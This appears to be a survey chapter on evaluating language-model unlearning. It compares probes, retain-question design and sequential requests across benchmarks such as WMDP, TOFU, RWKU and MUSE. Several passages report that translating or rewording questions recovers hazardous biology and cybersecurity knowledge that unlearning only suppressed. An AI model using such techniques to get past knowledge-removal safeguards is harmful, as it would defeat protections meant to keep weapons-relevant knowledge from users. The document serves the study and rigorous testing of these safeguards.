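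The table shows five of their eight WMDP results. The last column gives accuracy on only the questions that the model answered.

| Model and method | Subject | Original question | Best variant | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LLMU | Biology | 3.0% | 37.4% (Hindi) | 59% → 49% |
| Llama, LLMU | Cybersecurity | 1.0% | 17.8% (Farsi) | 51% → 47% |
| Llama, RMU | Biology | 10.8% | 21.3% (five mathematics examples) | 30% → 30% |
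| Zephyr, RMU | Biology | 14.6% | 29.3% (Hindi) | 39% → 32% |
| Zephyr, LLMU | Cybersecurity | 14.3% | 14.3% (no variant helped) | 64% → 64% |

Both rises of more than tenfold come from the same combination of model and method, and from translation rather than paraphrase in English. The other gains on WMDP range from zero to 173%. On a separate test of forgetting biology in general, the best variants about tripled accuracy.

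The ratios can be this large because the starting scores are far below the 25% that guessing would give. These models left most questions unanswered, and a missing answer counted as wrong. Dividing overall accuracy by accuracy when the model answered gives the share of questions answered. For Llama with LLMU, translating the questions raised this share from 5% to 77% in biology and from 2% to 38% in cybersecurity, but the answers it gave were no more accurate than before. Doshi and Stickland had also chosen their unlearned models partly by requiring an accuracy below 20%, which favours models that don't answer.

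Their experiment is good evidence that unlearning had trained these models to avoid certain questions and that translation got around this, but weaker evidence of how much knowledge the models retained. The 17.8% accuracy in Farsi is below the guessing level. Each of the other figures is the best of 42 attempts, and if the attempts were independent, the best score from random guessing on the biology questions would be about 28%. Llama's 37.4% in Hindi is clearly above that, but Zephyr's 29.3% is only just above it. WMDP's usual scoring would have avoided the low starting scores because it always records an answer.

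Rewording a question can also affect models that have unlearned nothing. Thaker and colleagues note that translating a question, reordering its options or turning multiple choice into sentence completion changes the results of ordinary language-model tests. An evaluator should therefore try every variant on the target model as well. If Hindi lowers the target model's accuracy from 71% to 50%, then an unlearned model that scores 37% in Hindi has kept more knowledge than it seems to have.

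### Questions with more than one step

A model may fail to name Marlow's city and still name its river. To test for this kind of knowledge at scale, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, generate questions from what the target model itself knows:

1. They ask the target model about a person and split its answer into simple facts, such as "Stephen King wrote *The Shining*".
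2. They ask about the things that those facts mention, following fewer of them at each round. Three rounds produce about 140 linked items per person.
3. They merge different names for the same thing and drop items that have little to do with the person.
4. They turn single facts into direct questions, and chains of facts into questions with two or three steps. One two-step question asks who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance.

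Building the set of facts takes between 228 and 1,942 calls to the model. This is done once for each person and model, and the set can then be reused for any number of unlearning methods. The generated questions cover about 78% of RWKU's questions and 66% of TOFU's.

The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the people in RWKU. ULD subtracts the logits of a small helper model that has learned the forget set.

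| Method | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 98.6 | 97.2 | 84.1 |
| ULD | 11.2 | 18.7 | 28.1 |
| NPO | 16.2 | 22.9 | 30.7 |
| Task vectors | 28.3 | 44.5 | 54.1 |
| Average of 12 methods | 20.1 | 27.0 | 33.9 |

All 12 methods leaked more with each added step. The target model was less accurate on three-step questions, so the averages understate the difference. The unlearned models kept 20% of the target model's accuracy on direct questions and 40% on three-step questions. Using an alias for the middle item in a two-step question increased leakage by another 2.4 points. The methods ranked in much the same order as on RWKU's own measures, with a rank correlation of 0.87, so multi-step questions mainly change how much knowledge seems to remain.

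Shah and colleagues suggest that the model answers direct and two-step questions by different routes, and that unlearning may disrupt the first but leave the second intact. They used Patchscopes, a technique that turns a model's internal activations into readable text. On a direct question, the target model identified the author in its middle layers. On a two-step question, it identified the book in layers 1 to 11 and the author in layers 12 to 32. They did not test whether blocking the second route stops the leaks, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. Alternatively, longer questions may simply contain more clues, since a character and a hotel from the same novel both point to its author.

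Multi-step questions don't always reveal more. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six unlearning methods on three models, using facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. It used six kinds of multi-step question. One kind requires the model to follow a chain of facts, like the question about Marlow's river. The others require it to apply a general rule to a case, recognise an alias, find what several things have in common, eliminate alternatives, or reason backwards from something false.

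They measure forgetting as the percentage of the target model's accuracy that is gone. By this measure, chain questions revealed more than direct ones in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and method, which is hardly a rule. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Direct | Chain | Elimination | Backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
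| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| Task vectors | 59.0 | 63.5 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 10.6 |

NPO seems to have removed 72% of the knowledge when the model is asked direct questions, but 27% when it is asked backwards ones. For RMU, elimination questions give a much higher removal figure than direct ones. A high figure can also mean that unlearning damaged the model's reasoning, so an evaluator should include similar multi-step questions about permitted facts.

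Two-step questions raise the issue of whether a model must also forget facts that imply the one removed. If it has forgotten Marlow's city but retains the fact that she crossed the Tagus to get to school, it can work out the city. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* tests for this by linking related facts in a graph and having a language model judge whether the forgotten fact still follows from the others. This may not matter to a company that only promised to delete a particular sentence, but it probably matters to someone who wants their whereabouts forgotten.

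Generating questions automatically works badly for hazardous knowledge. Shah and colleagues found that models answer inconsistently about obscure expert subjects such as those in WMDP, which makes it hard to extract the facts needed to build the questions. Experts would probably need to write multi-step questions for WMDP.

### When the model acts as an agent

An agent produces much more text than a final answer. *K-Bench* runs each model in a loop where it writes out its reasoning, calls search or database tools, reads the results and then answers. The benchmark then prompts the model for a summary. It counts a leak if the secret appears in any of six parts of this record: the reasoning, the tool-call arguments, the tool results, the retrieved passages, the answer or the summary.

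With the secret in the weights and no unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B revealed it in the final answer to 15.2% of the questions. Adding the summary raised the figure to 68.2%, and the other four parts added nothing. Some of this difference is due to the format, because 45% of the runs went wrong and many of those gave no usable final answer. But the figure also rose from 19.0% to 41.5% on Mistral-7B, whose agents rarely broke the format.

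This affects judgements about unlearning methods. For Llama with the secret in its weights, four of six judgements changed when the evaluation covered the whole record instead of just the answer, compared with only one of nine for Mistral-7B.

*K-Bench* also tests secrets in the prompt or in a database. With the secret in a database, StaR, a method that filters the agent's reasoning, reduced leaks in the answer from 83.2% to 46.3%. But the secret still appeared in the tool results 85.7% of the time, about as often as without the filter, which matters if users can see those results or logs record them. Since the secret was never in the model's weights, this isn't a failure to unlearn, and the remedy is to delete the database record.

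The benchmark tested 20 published methods on secrets in the weights, and none demonstrably removed them. The best result came from ECO, which detects questions about a person the model is supposed to forget and replaces the name with noise before the model processes it. On Llama, it reduced leaks from 68.2% to 0.3%. But ECO doesn't change the weights, so the model still contains the secret. Even a model that passes every probe may still contain the secret and just fail to recognize the question.

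### A procedure for choosing and reporting probes

The right combination depends on what the developer claims.

| Claim | Probes to combine |
|---|---|
| Users no longer get the fact by asking | Direct questions in several wordings and languages |
| The model no longer reproduces a text | Continuations from many points in the text, and blanks |
| The model no longer knows a fact | Multiple choice, direct questions, blanks and two-step questions |
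| The model no longer has hazardous knowledge | Multiple choice, written answers without options, translations, and multi-step questions by experts |
| A deployed agent no longer reveals the fact | Direct questions, with a search of the whole record |

The following steps make the results comparable:

1. Write every probe about the same facts. Otherwise a difference between blanks and questions may only mean that the blanks covered easier facts.

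2. Run each probe on the target model, the unlearned model and a control that never learned the facts. The control can be a retrained model or, where none exists, the target model with questions about similar facts that it never saw.

3. Ask each multiple-choice question four times, with the right answer in a different position each time, and count the fact as known only if the model is right every time. A guesser manages this on 0.4% of the facts, and a model that always picks the same letter never does. Counting a fact as known after one right answer in four would credit the guesser with 68%.

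4. Count right answers, wrong answers, refusals and nonsense separately. If refusals are common, add blanks and translations. If nonsense is common, check the model's writing on permitted subjects before calling the result unlearning.

5. Convert each score to the share of knowledge that remains,

$$r = \frac{u - c}{t - c}$$

where $u$, $t$ and $c$ are the scores of the unlearned model, the target model and the control. If multiple-choice accuracy falls from 71% to 30% and the control scores 25%, then $r$ = 5/46, or 11%.

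6. Report $r$ for every probe, and base any claim of removal on the highest value rather than the average. Also report the share of facts that at least one probe recovered, with the same figure for the control, because more probes give a guesser more chances.

7. State any disagreement in the headline result. For "I don't know" training on RWKU, taking the control's score as zero, a fair summary would be: "The model keeps 18% of its score on direct questions and 85% on blanks. It refuses questions about these people but still knows most of the facts."

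## Choosing what the model must still know

How much damage an unlearning method seems to do depends heavily on the retain questions. Almost any method of removing bioweapons knowledge will look precise if those questions are about Roman history, but few will if they are about ordinary virology.

### Where retain questions come from

Benchmarks draw their retain questions from three main places:

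- The same source as the forget set. TOFU asks about the remaining invented authors, and MUSE News asks about other BBC articles.
- Related material. MUSE Books asks about a Harry Potter fan wiki, and RWKU has 11,379 probes about people and things closely connected with its 200 famous people.
- General ability. WMDP's creators used MMLU for knowledge and MT-Bench for conversation.

Retain questions from the same source as the forget set can be easy to separate from it. In TOFU, nearly every question-answer pair contains the full name of the author it is about. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that replaces the answer with a refusal if the question or answer contains a forgotten author's name. With 20 authors to forget, it blocked 99.7% of the forget questions and none of the retain questions, without any change to the model.

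WMDP has a similar weakness. The first version of ECO, the method that adds noise to questions it recognizes as forbidden, used a classifier that separated WMDP from MMLU perfectly. But the standard test program starts each question with a line that names its subject, and that line contains the word "college" for many MMLU questions but no WMDP questions. When Thaker and colleagues removed the line, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, which is worse than chance. Retain questions should therefore have the same format as forget questions, or a method can succeed by recognizing the format.

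### Retain data for training and retain questions for scoring

Retain data can differ from the questions used to measure damage to the model's other knowledge. For example, Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles as the retain data for RMU and tested the resulting model on MMLU. In TOFU, the retain data and the test questions can be identical.

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) show in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* how misleading that overlap can be. They used NPO to make Llama-3.2-3B forget the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster while training it on retain questions about related topics. Accuracy rose from 28% to 77% on those retain questions but fell from 36% to 21% on new questions about equally close topics. An evaluator who reused the training questions would have concluded that unlearning had improved the model's knowledge of spaceflight.

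The choice of training data also affects how much damage a method does. In that experiment, the training data included nothing about the shuttle except the disaster. The target model answered 44% of questions about the shuttle's other history, such as the year of its first flight, but four of the six unlearned models answered none. Peleg and colleagues then trained on SUITE, their own set of retain questions, which covers the shuttle itself and many other topics. Gradient difference's average retain score rose from 24% to 45%, compared with 51% for the target model. Most methods improved, though NPO's score fell by a point.

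Li and colleagues similarly suspected that unlearning on WMDP damaged ordinary knowledge of virology and computer security partly because they used Wikipedia articles as retain data, which don't help a method distinguish hazardous knowledge from the harmless knowledge close to it. A comparison of two methods is therefore fair only if both trained on the same retain data.

### How distance changes the result

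In TOFU, Maini and colleagues found that unlearning lowered scores most on the other invented authors, less on real authors and hardly at all on world facts. Scores on the invented authors probably fell most because the model had learned about all of them in the same fine-tuning run and in the same format. World facts are the least sensitive test of the three, so almost any method would look harmless in a paper that reported only those.

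The pattern is more serious in WMDP, where the knowledge closest to the unlearned material is real and useful. The next table gives Zephyr-7B's accuracy on parts of MMLU before and after RMU. The last column gives the share of the original knowledge that remains, corrected for guessing in the same way as the WMDP scores.

| MMLU subject | Before | After RMU | Knowledge kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.4% | 25.9% | 3% |
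| Computer security | 65.0% | 45.0% | 50% |
| College biology | 68.1% | 63.2% | 89% |
| College computer science | 50.0% | 49.0% | 96% |
| All 57 subjects | 58.1% | 57.1% | 97% |

By this measure, the model lost nearly all its knowledge of virology, but its overall score fell by only one point. If all 57 subjects counted equally, a loss of 26.5 points in one of them would lower the average by 26.5/57, or 0.46 points. The 20 points lost in computer security would add another 0.35. A method could therefore wipe out both of the subjects that people such as virologists and security staff need most, yet lower the overall score by only about one point.

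Pooled scores remain common. *ICCU* (2026), which tests a method based on refusal rules, reports one score for all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* also reports a second score, Adj-MMLU, apparently for adjacent subjects. After its method, NSRU, removed cybersecurity knowledge, the overall score fell by 0.2 points and the Adj-MMLU score by 3.0.

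SUITE measures distance more finely. For each topic to forget, Peleg and colleagues wrote questions in 16 tiers. For the Challenger disaster, tier 0 covers other facts about the same shuttle, the next tiers cover similar shuttles and disasters, and the highest tiers cover distant topics. Methods may train on half of the questions in tiers 0 to 10, but on none in tiers 11 to 15. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B after it had unlearned four topics. JensUn++ is the paper's method, which trains the model to refuse questions about the topics to forget and keep its original predictions on everything else.

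| Method | Tier 0 | Tiers 1–10 | Tiers 11–15 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 42.5 | 57.2 | 58.0 |
| Gradient difference | 17.3 | 37.2 | 47.0 | 57.2 |
| NPO | 24.0 | 30.9 | 45.4 | 58.2 |
| JensUn++ | 38.7 | 40.1 | 54.6 | 57.8 |

MMLU scores barely differ among the three methods, and NPO even gains slightly. On tier 0, however, gradient difference loses 27 points and JensUn++ loses 5. Both older methods also lose at least 10 points even on the distant topics of tiers 11 to 15, which were not part of their training.

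### Harmless questions close to the hazardous ones

Even MMLU's virology questions are easier and more general than WMDP's. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) introduced WMDP++ in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* to test harmless knowledge at a level similar to WMDP's. They had GPT-5.2 sort WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions into 25 categories each, then write four harmless questions per category in the same style. The new biology questions cover topics such as how a virus works or how to diagnose an infection, but not how to produce or enhance a virus.

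On these 100 biology questions, called boundary questions, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 98% to 47%. The model's overall MMLU score fell by only one point, and its score on MMLU's high-school and college biology questions fell by three. Testing the model on the most relevant MMLU subjects would therefore not have revealed the problem.

The boundary scores start much higher than the WMDP scores, so comparing drops in points exaggerates how much more the models lost on the harmless questions than on the hazardous ones. The next table shows the percentage of Zephyr's original knowledge that remained, after correcting both sets of scores for guessing. ELM trains a model to respond to hazardous text as a novice would, and OrthoGrad removes the part of each forgetting step that conflicts with the retain data.

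| Method | WMDP biology | Boundary biology | School and college biology | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 16 | 30 | 94 | 97 |
| ELM | 4 | 4 | 45 | 82 |
| NPO | 1 | 1 | 26 | 51 |
| SimNPO | 50 | 58 | 75 | 66 |
| OrthoGrad | 14 | 15 | 70 | 82 |

Four of the five methods kept about the same share of the harmless knowledge as of the hazardous knowledge, or slightly more. SimNPO did the least damage to performance on the boundary questions, mainly because it removed the least. RMU kept about twice as large a share of the harmless knowledge as of the hazardous, but with only 100 questions, that difference is about as large as the margin of error. These methods seem to remove knowledge of an area of biology without separating the harmless parts from the dangerous ones.

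The exact figures warrant caution. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only language models checked the biology ones. Llama-3-8B answered every biology question correctly before unlearning, which is surprising for questions meant to require a doctorate and suggests that the wrong options were easy to rule out. Diamant and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its WMDP and MMLU scores, so they did not look for settings that forget slightly less but give better boundary results.

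A drop can also mean that the model still has the knowledge but isn't showing it. When Diamant and colleagues put solved boundary questions before each new one, the ELM version of Zephyr's score rose from 28% to 93%, while RMU's fell from 47% to 25%. Users are harmed about as much whether the knowledge is lost or only hidden, but a developer might be able to repair the ELM model more easily.

### Mapping the damage with RippleBench

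WMDP++ tests one band of knowledge just outside the forget set. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, try to measure the damage at every distance. They define it as the average loss of accuracy on concepts at distance $x$ from a concept $c$ that the model should forget:

$$\mathcal{R}_c(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c' :\, d(c,c')=x}\big[U(\theta, c') - U(\theta', c')\big]$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two concepts, $U$ is accuracy on questions about a concept, $\theta$ is the target model and $\theta'$ is the unlearned model. The result is a curve instead of a single number.

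To build the questions, Claude Sonnet 4 first named the topic of each WMDP biology question, which gave 584 topics. For each topic, a search system found the 1,000 closest Wikipedia articles, and Claude wrote five questions from each. Removing duplicates left 352,961 questions. For influenza B, for example, the closest articles cover other influenza viruses. Those around rank 100 cover other respiratory viruses, those around rank 400 cover general medical topics such as herd immunity, and those beyond rank 500 are mostly unrelated.

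Rinberg and colleagues tested eight methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. All of them did less damage further from the target, but the pattern varied. Under ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance, whereas gradient difference and TAR, a method designed to withstand further training, caused large losses at every distance. The curve of accuracy against distance was nearly the same on four models for ELM and on two for RMU, so its shape seems to depend more on the method than on the model.

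They also found that accuracy on WMDP fell much further than accuracy on the closest Wikipedia questions, and concluded that the methods suppress answers to particular questions but leave the surrounding concepts largely intact. This seems to be the opposite of the WMDP++ result, in which harmless questions suffered almost as much as hazardous ones.

The methods are unlikely to have unlearned the exact questions, because they normally train on WMDP's documents and not on its questions. A difference in style is a more plausible explanation. WMDP++ imitates WMDP's technical wording, while RippleBench's questions come from encyclopedia articles, so a method that reacts to technical language would lower scores on WMDP++ more than on RippleBench.

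The answer key may also contribute to the gap. In RippleBench, C is the right answer 44% of the time and A only 10%. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect their comparisons because every model gets the same questions. But some unlearned models choose the same letter every time. One that always chose C would score 44% on RippleBench and only about 25% on a test with balanced answers, so it would appear to have kept knowledge of the neighbouring topics. Shuffling the options would show how much of the gap this explains.

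Distance is only approximate. Rinberg and colleagues asked people which of two articles was closer to a topic. When one article was among the ten nearest and the other was distant, 85% to 97% of the answers agreed with the search system. When both were distant, agreement was no better than chance. An article can also be far from one WMDP topic and close to another, which makes the curve less clear. Broad bands of distance are therefore more reliable than exact ranks.

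### Facts that appear in both sets

Some facts appear both in the text a model must forget and in text it may keep. A newspaper may ask a developer to remove its report of an earthquake, but the model may also have read about the earthquake in Wikipedia. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tests this case with five documents about 120 invented professors. Each document is written in a different style, such as an interview or a list. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document also has 12 professors of its own. When the model is made to forget one document, it should lose the 12 professors found only there but still know the 60 who also appear in the others.

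The scores below are for Llama-3-8B. They are ROUGE-L scores on a scale from 0 to 100, except for general ability, which is the average of six standard tests.

| Model | Only in the forgotten document | Shared | Only in other documents | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained model | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
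| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
| Task vectors | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 40.3 |

None of the nine methods tested came close to the retrained model. They scored 25% to 66% lower than it did on shared facts, and all nine left far too much information in the model about the 12 professors it should have forgotten. General ability fell by at most 12%, so a test of general ability alone would again have missed most of the damage.

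Some of this loss follows from the experiment's design. Jeung and colleagues ran each method until its score on facts found only in the other documents fell below 70, so every method had to do noticeable damage before it could stop, and the size of the losses in that column is little evidence about the methods. The shared facts are better evidence. For eight of the nine methods, the proportional loss was larger on the shared facts than on the facts found only in the other documents, even though the model had read the shared facts in five documents.

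### Questions that mix forbidden and permitted knowledge

Benchmarks usually pose each retain question on its own, but real users combine subjects. Thaker and colleagues tested this by joining two TOFU questions, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. In one pair, the model had to name an author born in Astana in 1952 and another born in Accra in 1953. The retrained model behaved as an unlearned model should, failing to name the first author, who was not in its training data, and naming the second correctly.

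The model trained to say "I don't know" refused the whole request. On this pair, ECO answered both questions correctly, including the one about the author it was supposed to forget. Across all the pairs, both methods did much worse on the retain question than when it was asked alone, usually because they refused both questions. A method that first decides whether a request is forbidden has trouble with requests that are only partly forbidden. Gradient ascent's scores hardly changed, although they were lower to begin with.

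Their second change was to replace one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that is frequent in WMDP's biology documents. They left out questions with words such as "except", for which the new option might have been right. The new option is usually absurd, which should make a question easier, and the original Zephyr model's accuracy did generally rise. After unlearning with RMU, however, accuracy across MMLU dropped by about 28 points, to near the level of guessing. A version of RMU with extra training against attacks scored below that level.

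Because RMU disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text, a single term from such text may trigger the disruption. In Peleg and colleagues' experiment on the shuttle disaster, every capitalized "Challenger" triggered it, even in questions unrelated to the shuttle, but the lower-case word did not.

The size of the effect depends on the inserted term. For BLUR, a benchmark of overlap between forget and retain knowledge, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) drew the term from a long list of those in the forget data. RMU's accuracy fell from 61% to 50%, a much smaller loss than with "SARS-CoV-2". NPO's fell by less than a percentage point, and SCRUB's rose slightly. The swapped option is therefore a useful test for RMU and similar methods, but it may miss problems in methods that fail in other ways.

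BLUR also extends the paired questions to WMDP, RWKU and Harry Potter. It uses ROUGE-L recall to measure how much of the target model's answer to a retain question also appears in the unlearned model's answer. For gradient ascent, pairing the retain question with a forget question reduced recall from 0.31 to 0.14 on Harry Potter and from 0.23 to 0.06 on WMDP.

These drops are probably larger than unlearning alone would cause. Hu and colleagues did not report the target model's score on paired questions, and a model that has unlearned nothing may also answer differently when given two questions at once. In one of their printed examples, the target model described Euler's theorem differently when the question was paired than when it was asked alone. The measure also has a problem on Harry Potter, where gradient ascent scored 0.29 on forget questions and 0.31 on unpaired retain questions. Hu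 and colleagues treat the 0.29 as successful forgetting, but by the same measure the method changed answers to the retain questions almost as much.

### Whether some neighbouring knowledge should be lost

All these tests count a loss of neighbouring knowledge as damage, but some researchers disagree with this. Under RWKU, a model should forget a famous person completely and still answer questions about that person's close connections. Thaker and colleagues object that this assumes the two kinds of knowledge are separate. RWKU's baseline methods could not do well on both, and Thaker and colleagues suggest that no method may be able to. For a similar reason, Hu and colleagues left RWKU's neighbour questions out of BLUR and chose subjects with no link to RWKU's 200 people.

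Rinberg and colleagues accept that some loss of harmless knowledge is unavoidable. A model can piece together a dangerous capability from harmless facts, so removing the capability permanently may require removing some of those facts. They contrast this with accidental losses, such as when a method suppresses knowledge of two researchers together because their names often appear in the same texts. Their benchmark doesn't specify how much loss is acceptable at any distance.

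For a privacy or copyright request, a model retrained without the data in question largely shows what the unlearned model should retain. In DUSK, the retrained model retains 98% of the shared facts, so an unlearning method that loses them has damaged the model. If the retrained model does worse than the original on a neighbouring question, the unlearned model should too.

Hazardous knowledge has no retrained model to compare against, so somebody has to decide what the model must still know. Hu and colleagues give the example of asking whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraine. Botox is a common medicine, but its active ingredient, botulinum toxin, is also a potential weapon. Diamant and colleagues consider any large loss on safe questions undesirable. Li and colleagues considered it a fault that their first method had removed introductory virology along with expert virology. By that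 standard, RMU's virology score of 25.9% reflects imprecise removal rather than a loss that safety requires.

Removing harmless facts is easier to justify as necessary when they are expert knowledge, because such a fact may be a real step towards a weapon. Even then, a developer should have to show that a less destructive method would leave the danger in place. Li and colleagues also suggest giving the public the unlearned model and giving approved users, such as virologists, the original. That would reduce the harm from losing expert knowledge, but it would not help a student with an introductory question.

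### A procedure for choosing retain questions

Suppose a developer wants to remove knowledge of how to make influenza viruses more dangerous. An evaluator could choose the retain questions as follows.

1. Before unlearning, write down what the model must lose, what it must keep and what remains in dispute. How flu vaccines work belongs with the knowledge to keep. For disputed questions, report the scores separately and don't count a loss as either success or damage. If a retrained model exists, use its answers to decide.

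2. Write questions in several bands of distance, such as harmless expert questions about influenza, other respiratory viruses, immunology, general biology and unrelated subjects. Have an expert check the nearest band, since mistakes there matter most.

3. Add questions that separate subject from wording. SUITE asks how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres, which has the same form as a question about the shuttle's flight, and how deep the Challenger Deep is, which shares a word with the forget set. Paired questions and swapped options test the same weakness in other ways.

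4. Use one format for forget and retain questions, with the right answers spread evenly over the four letters. Check that the target model scores well above the guessing level in every band, because a model can't lose knowledge it never had.

5. Keep the scoring questions out of training and out of the choice of settings. Hold back at least one whole subject, such as immunology, to see whether protection extends beyond the subjects in the retain data. State which retain data each method trained on.

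6. Use enough questions in each band. At an accuracy of about 50%, the margin of error is about 10 points with 100 questions and 5 points with 400. A hundred questions can reveal a collapse like RMU's on WMDP++, but not a moderate loss.

7. Run the paired and altered questions on the target model too. Report the share of knowledge kept in each band, along with a test of ordinary writing such as MT-Bench, and put the worst band in the headline result. For RMU on Zephyr, that would read: "The model keeps 97% of its general knowledge but only 3% of its knowledge of ordinary virology."

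## Setting how much is forgotten and in what order

A method that removes one biography cleanly may ruin a model when it has to remove fifty, either all at once or one at a time. Most published scores come from a single request of a fixed size, so they are weak evidence of how a method handles larger or successive requests.

### Why requests arrive at different times

Privacy requests come with deadlines. In an example from Lee and colleagues based on European data-protection law, a company has 30 days to fulfil each removal request. Alice asks first and Bob asks 31 days later, so the company has to unlearn Alice's data before Bob asks, then unlearn Bob's from the resulting model. Companies can still group requests that arrive close together, and *ICCU* assumes that a developer collects requests and processes them in periodic rounds.

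The order can matter even if the requests are unrelated. While the company unlearns Alice's data, Bob's is still in the retain set. A method such as gradient difference trains on that set, which may strengthen the model's memorization of Bob's data shortly before he asks for it to be forgotten. Alice's data must be removed from the retain set before the company unlearns Bob's, or the model will relearn it.

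For hazardous knowledge, the developer chooses the subject and usually wants all of it removed before release, so there is little reason to remove only part of it first. Papers therefore tend to treat unlearning as one large request.

### Forget-set size in TOFU

TOFU has three forget sets, with 1%, 5% and 10% of its authors. Forget quality, the p-value from comparing the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models, depends heavily on which of them a paper uses. According to Maini and colleagues, the test detects a difference at significance level $\alpha$ if the largest gap $D$ between the two distributions satisfies

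$$D > \sqrt{-\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\alpha}{2}}\;\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

where $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of truth ratios from the two models. At the 5% level the first factor is 1.358. Both models answer the same questions, so $n = m$ and the threshold is $1.358\sqrt{2/n}$. The last two columns of the table are calculations from this formula, not results from the TOFU paper.

| Forget set | Authors | Questions | Gap needed to fail at the 5% level | p-value for a gap of 0.20 |
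|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 10 | 200 | 0.14 | 0.0007 |
| 10% | 20 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.0000002 |

A model with a gap of 0.20 passes comfortably on 2 authors but fails badly on 20. These values are approximate because the formula assumes independent measurements, but the 20 questions about each author are related.

Comparing p-values across forget sets of different sizes can be misleading. In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, the Llama-3.2-1B target model has a negative log forget quality of 2.9 for 2 authors and 20.8 for 20. If the logarithms are to base 10, these scores correspond to gaps of about 0.43 and 0.35, so the target model is slightly further from the retrained model on the smaller forget set, even though its p-value there is about 18 orders of magnitude higher. Cai and colleagues report PerTA's log forget quality averaged over the three forget set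 sizes, and this average mostly reflects the largest set.

Reporting the gap alongside the p-value helps, but gaps measured with different numbers of questions are not fully comparable either. By chance alone, the gap between two equivalent models would average about 0.19 with 40 questions and 0.06 with 400.

The size of the forget set also changes how many updates a method trains for. Maini and colleagues ran five passes with 32 question-answer pairs per update, or about 6 updates for 2 authors and 62 for 20. Their methods did much more damage on the larger forget sets, but some of that damage may come from the extra updates rather than the extra authors. To separate the two, an evaluator would have to vary the number of updates while keeping the forget set fixed.

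### MUSE's tests of size and sequence

MUSE's scalability test measures the model after unlearning News forget sets of four sizes, from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens. Its sustainability test divides the same 3.3 million tokens into four requests of about 0.8 million and removes them one after another. Lee and colleagues ran both tests on gradient ascent, NPO and the versions of each that also use retain data. Utility fell as the forget set grew, and it tended to fall with each further request. Both tests end with the same articles removed, so the difference between their final results indicates how much more utility is lost when the removal is split into four requests.

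Lee and colleagues plot only utility in these tests, although their definitions allow for other measures. The plots don't show whether, after the fourth request, the model can again recite articles from the first, or whether membership inference still detects them. Utility also can't distinguish between methods that have already destroyed the model, as gradient ascent and NPO did after a single request on News.

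*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports scores after each of MUSE's four requests. Its method adds a training term to SimNPO that separates the model's internal representations of forget text from those of retain text. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Method and measure | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO, retained knowledge | 0.475 | 0.406 | 0.414 | 0.298 |
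| With the new term, retained knowledge | 0.423 | 0.405 | 0.441 | 0.410 |
| With a weaker new term, retained knowledge | 0.473 | 0.415 | 0.103 | 0.061 |
| SimNPO, forgetting | 0.556 | 0.807 | 0.801 | 1.000 |
| With the new term, forgetting | 0.839 | 0.766 | 0.713 | 0.604 |

After one request, the weaker term seems to preserve more knowledge than the full one, but by the third request it has ruined the model. A developer who tuned the method on a single request could easily choose the wrong setting.

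After four requests, the combined scores are close, at 0.489 with the full term and 0.460 for plain SimNPO, but the underlying trends are opposite. With the new term, the model keeps more of the retained knowledge but forgets less with each request, while plain SimNPO makes it forget more and damages it. The forgetting scores also cover each request separately, so they don't show whether the model later regained its knowledge of the first articles.

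More recent results suggest that sequences of unlearning requests remain difficult. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) scores methods from 0 to 1 on all six MUSE criteria for News. All seven existing methods in the comparison scored lowest on sustainability, from 0.431 for gradient difference to 0.603 for RapidUn.

### One person or fifty in RWKU

RWKU's main scores are averages over 100 separate models, each with knowledge of one person removed. A company with 50 removal requests would want a single model with knowledge of all 50 people removed.

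Jin and colleagues also tested this with batches of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Gradient ascent began to break the model at 30 people. NPO left the model's performance on both the forget and retain questions largely unchanged, so it failed to make the model forget. "I don't know" training was the most stable and had little effect on neighbouring knowledge. But it teaches the model to refuse, and stability over a large batch is less valuable if the model still holds the facts.

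A batch test also can't reveal order effects, since it removes everyone at once.

### Sequences of up to 300 requests

Methods that balance forgetting and utility on one request often falter when requests arrive over time, according to *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025). Most tests of this have used fewer than ten requests. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) extended the sequence to 300 requests. Their benchmark, PCH, has 600 texts written by GPT-4o, with equal numbers of personal, copyright and "harmful" examples. They divided the texts at random into a forget set and a retain set.

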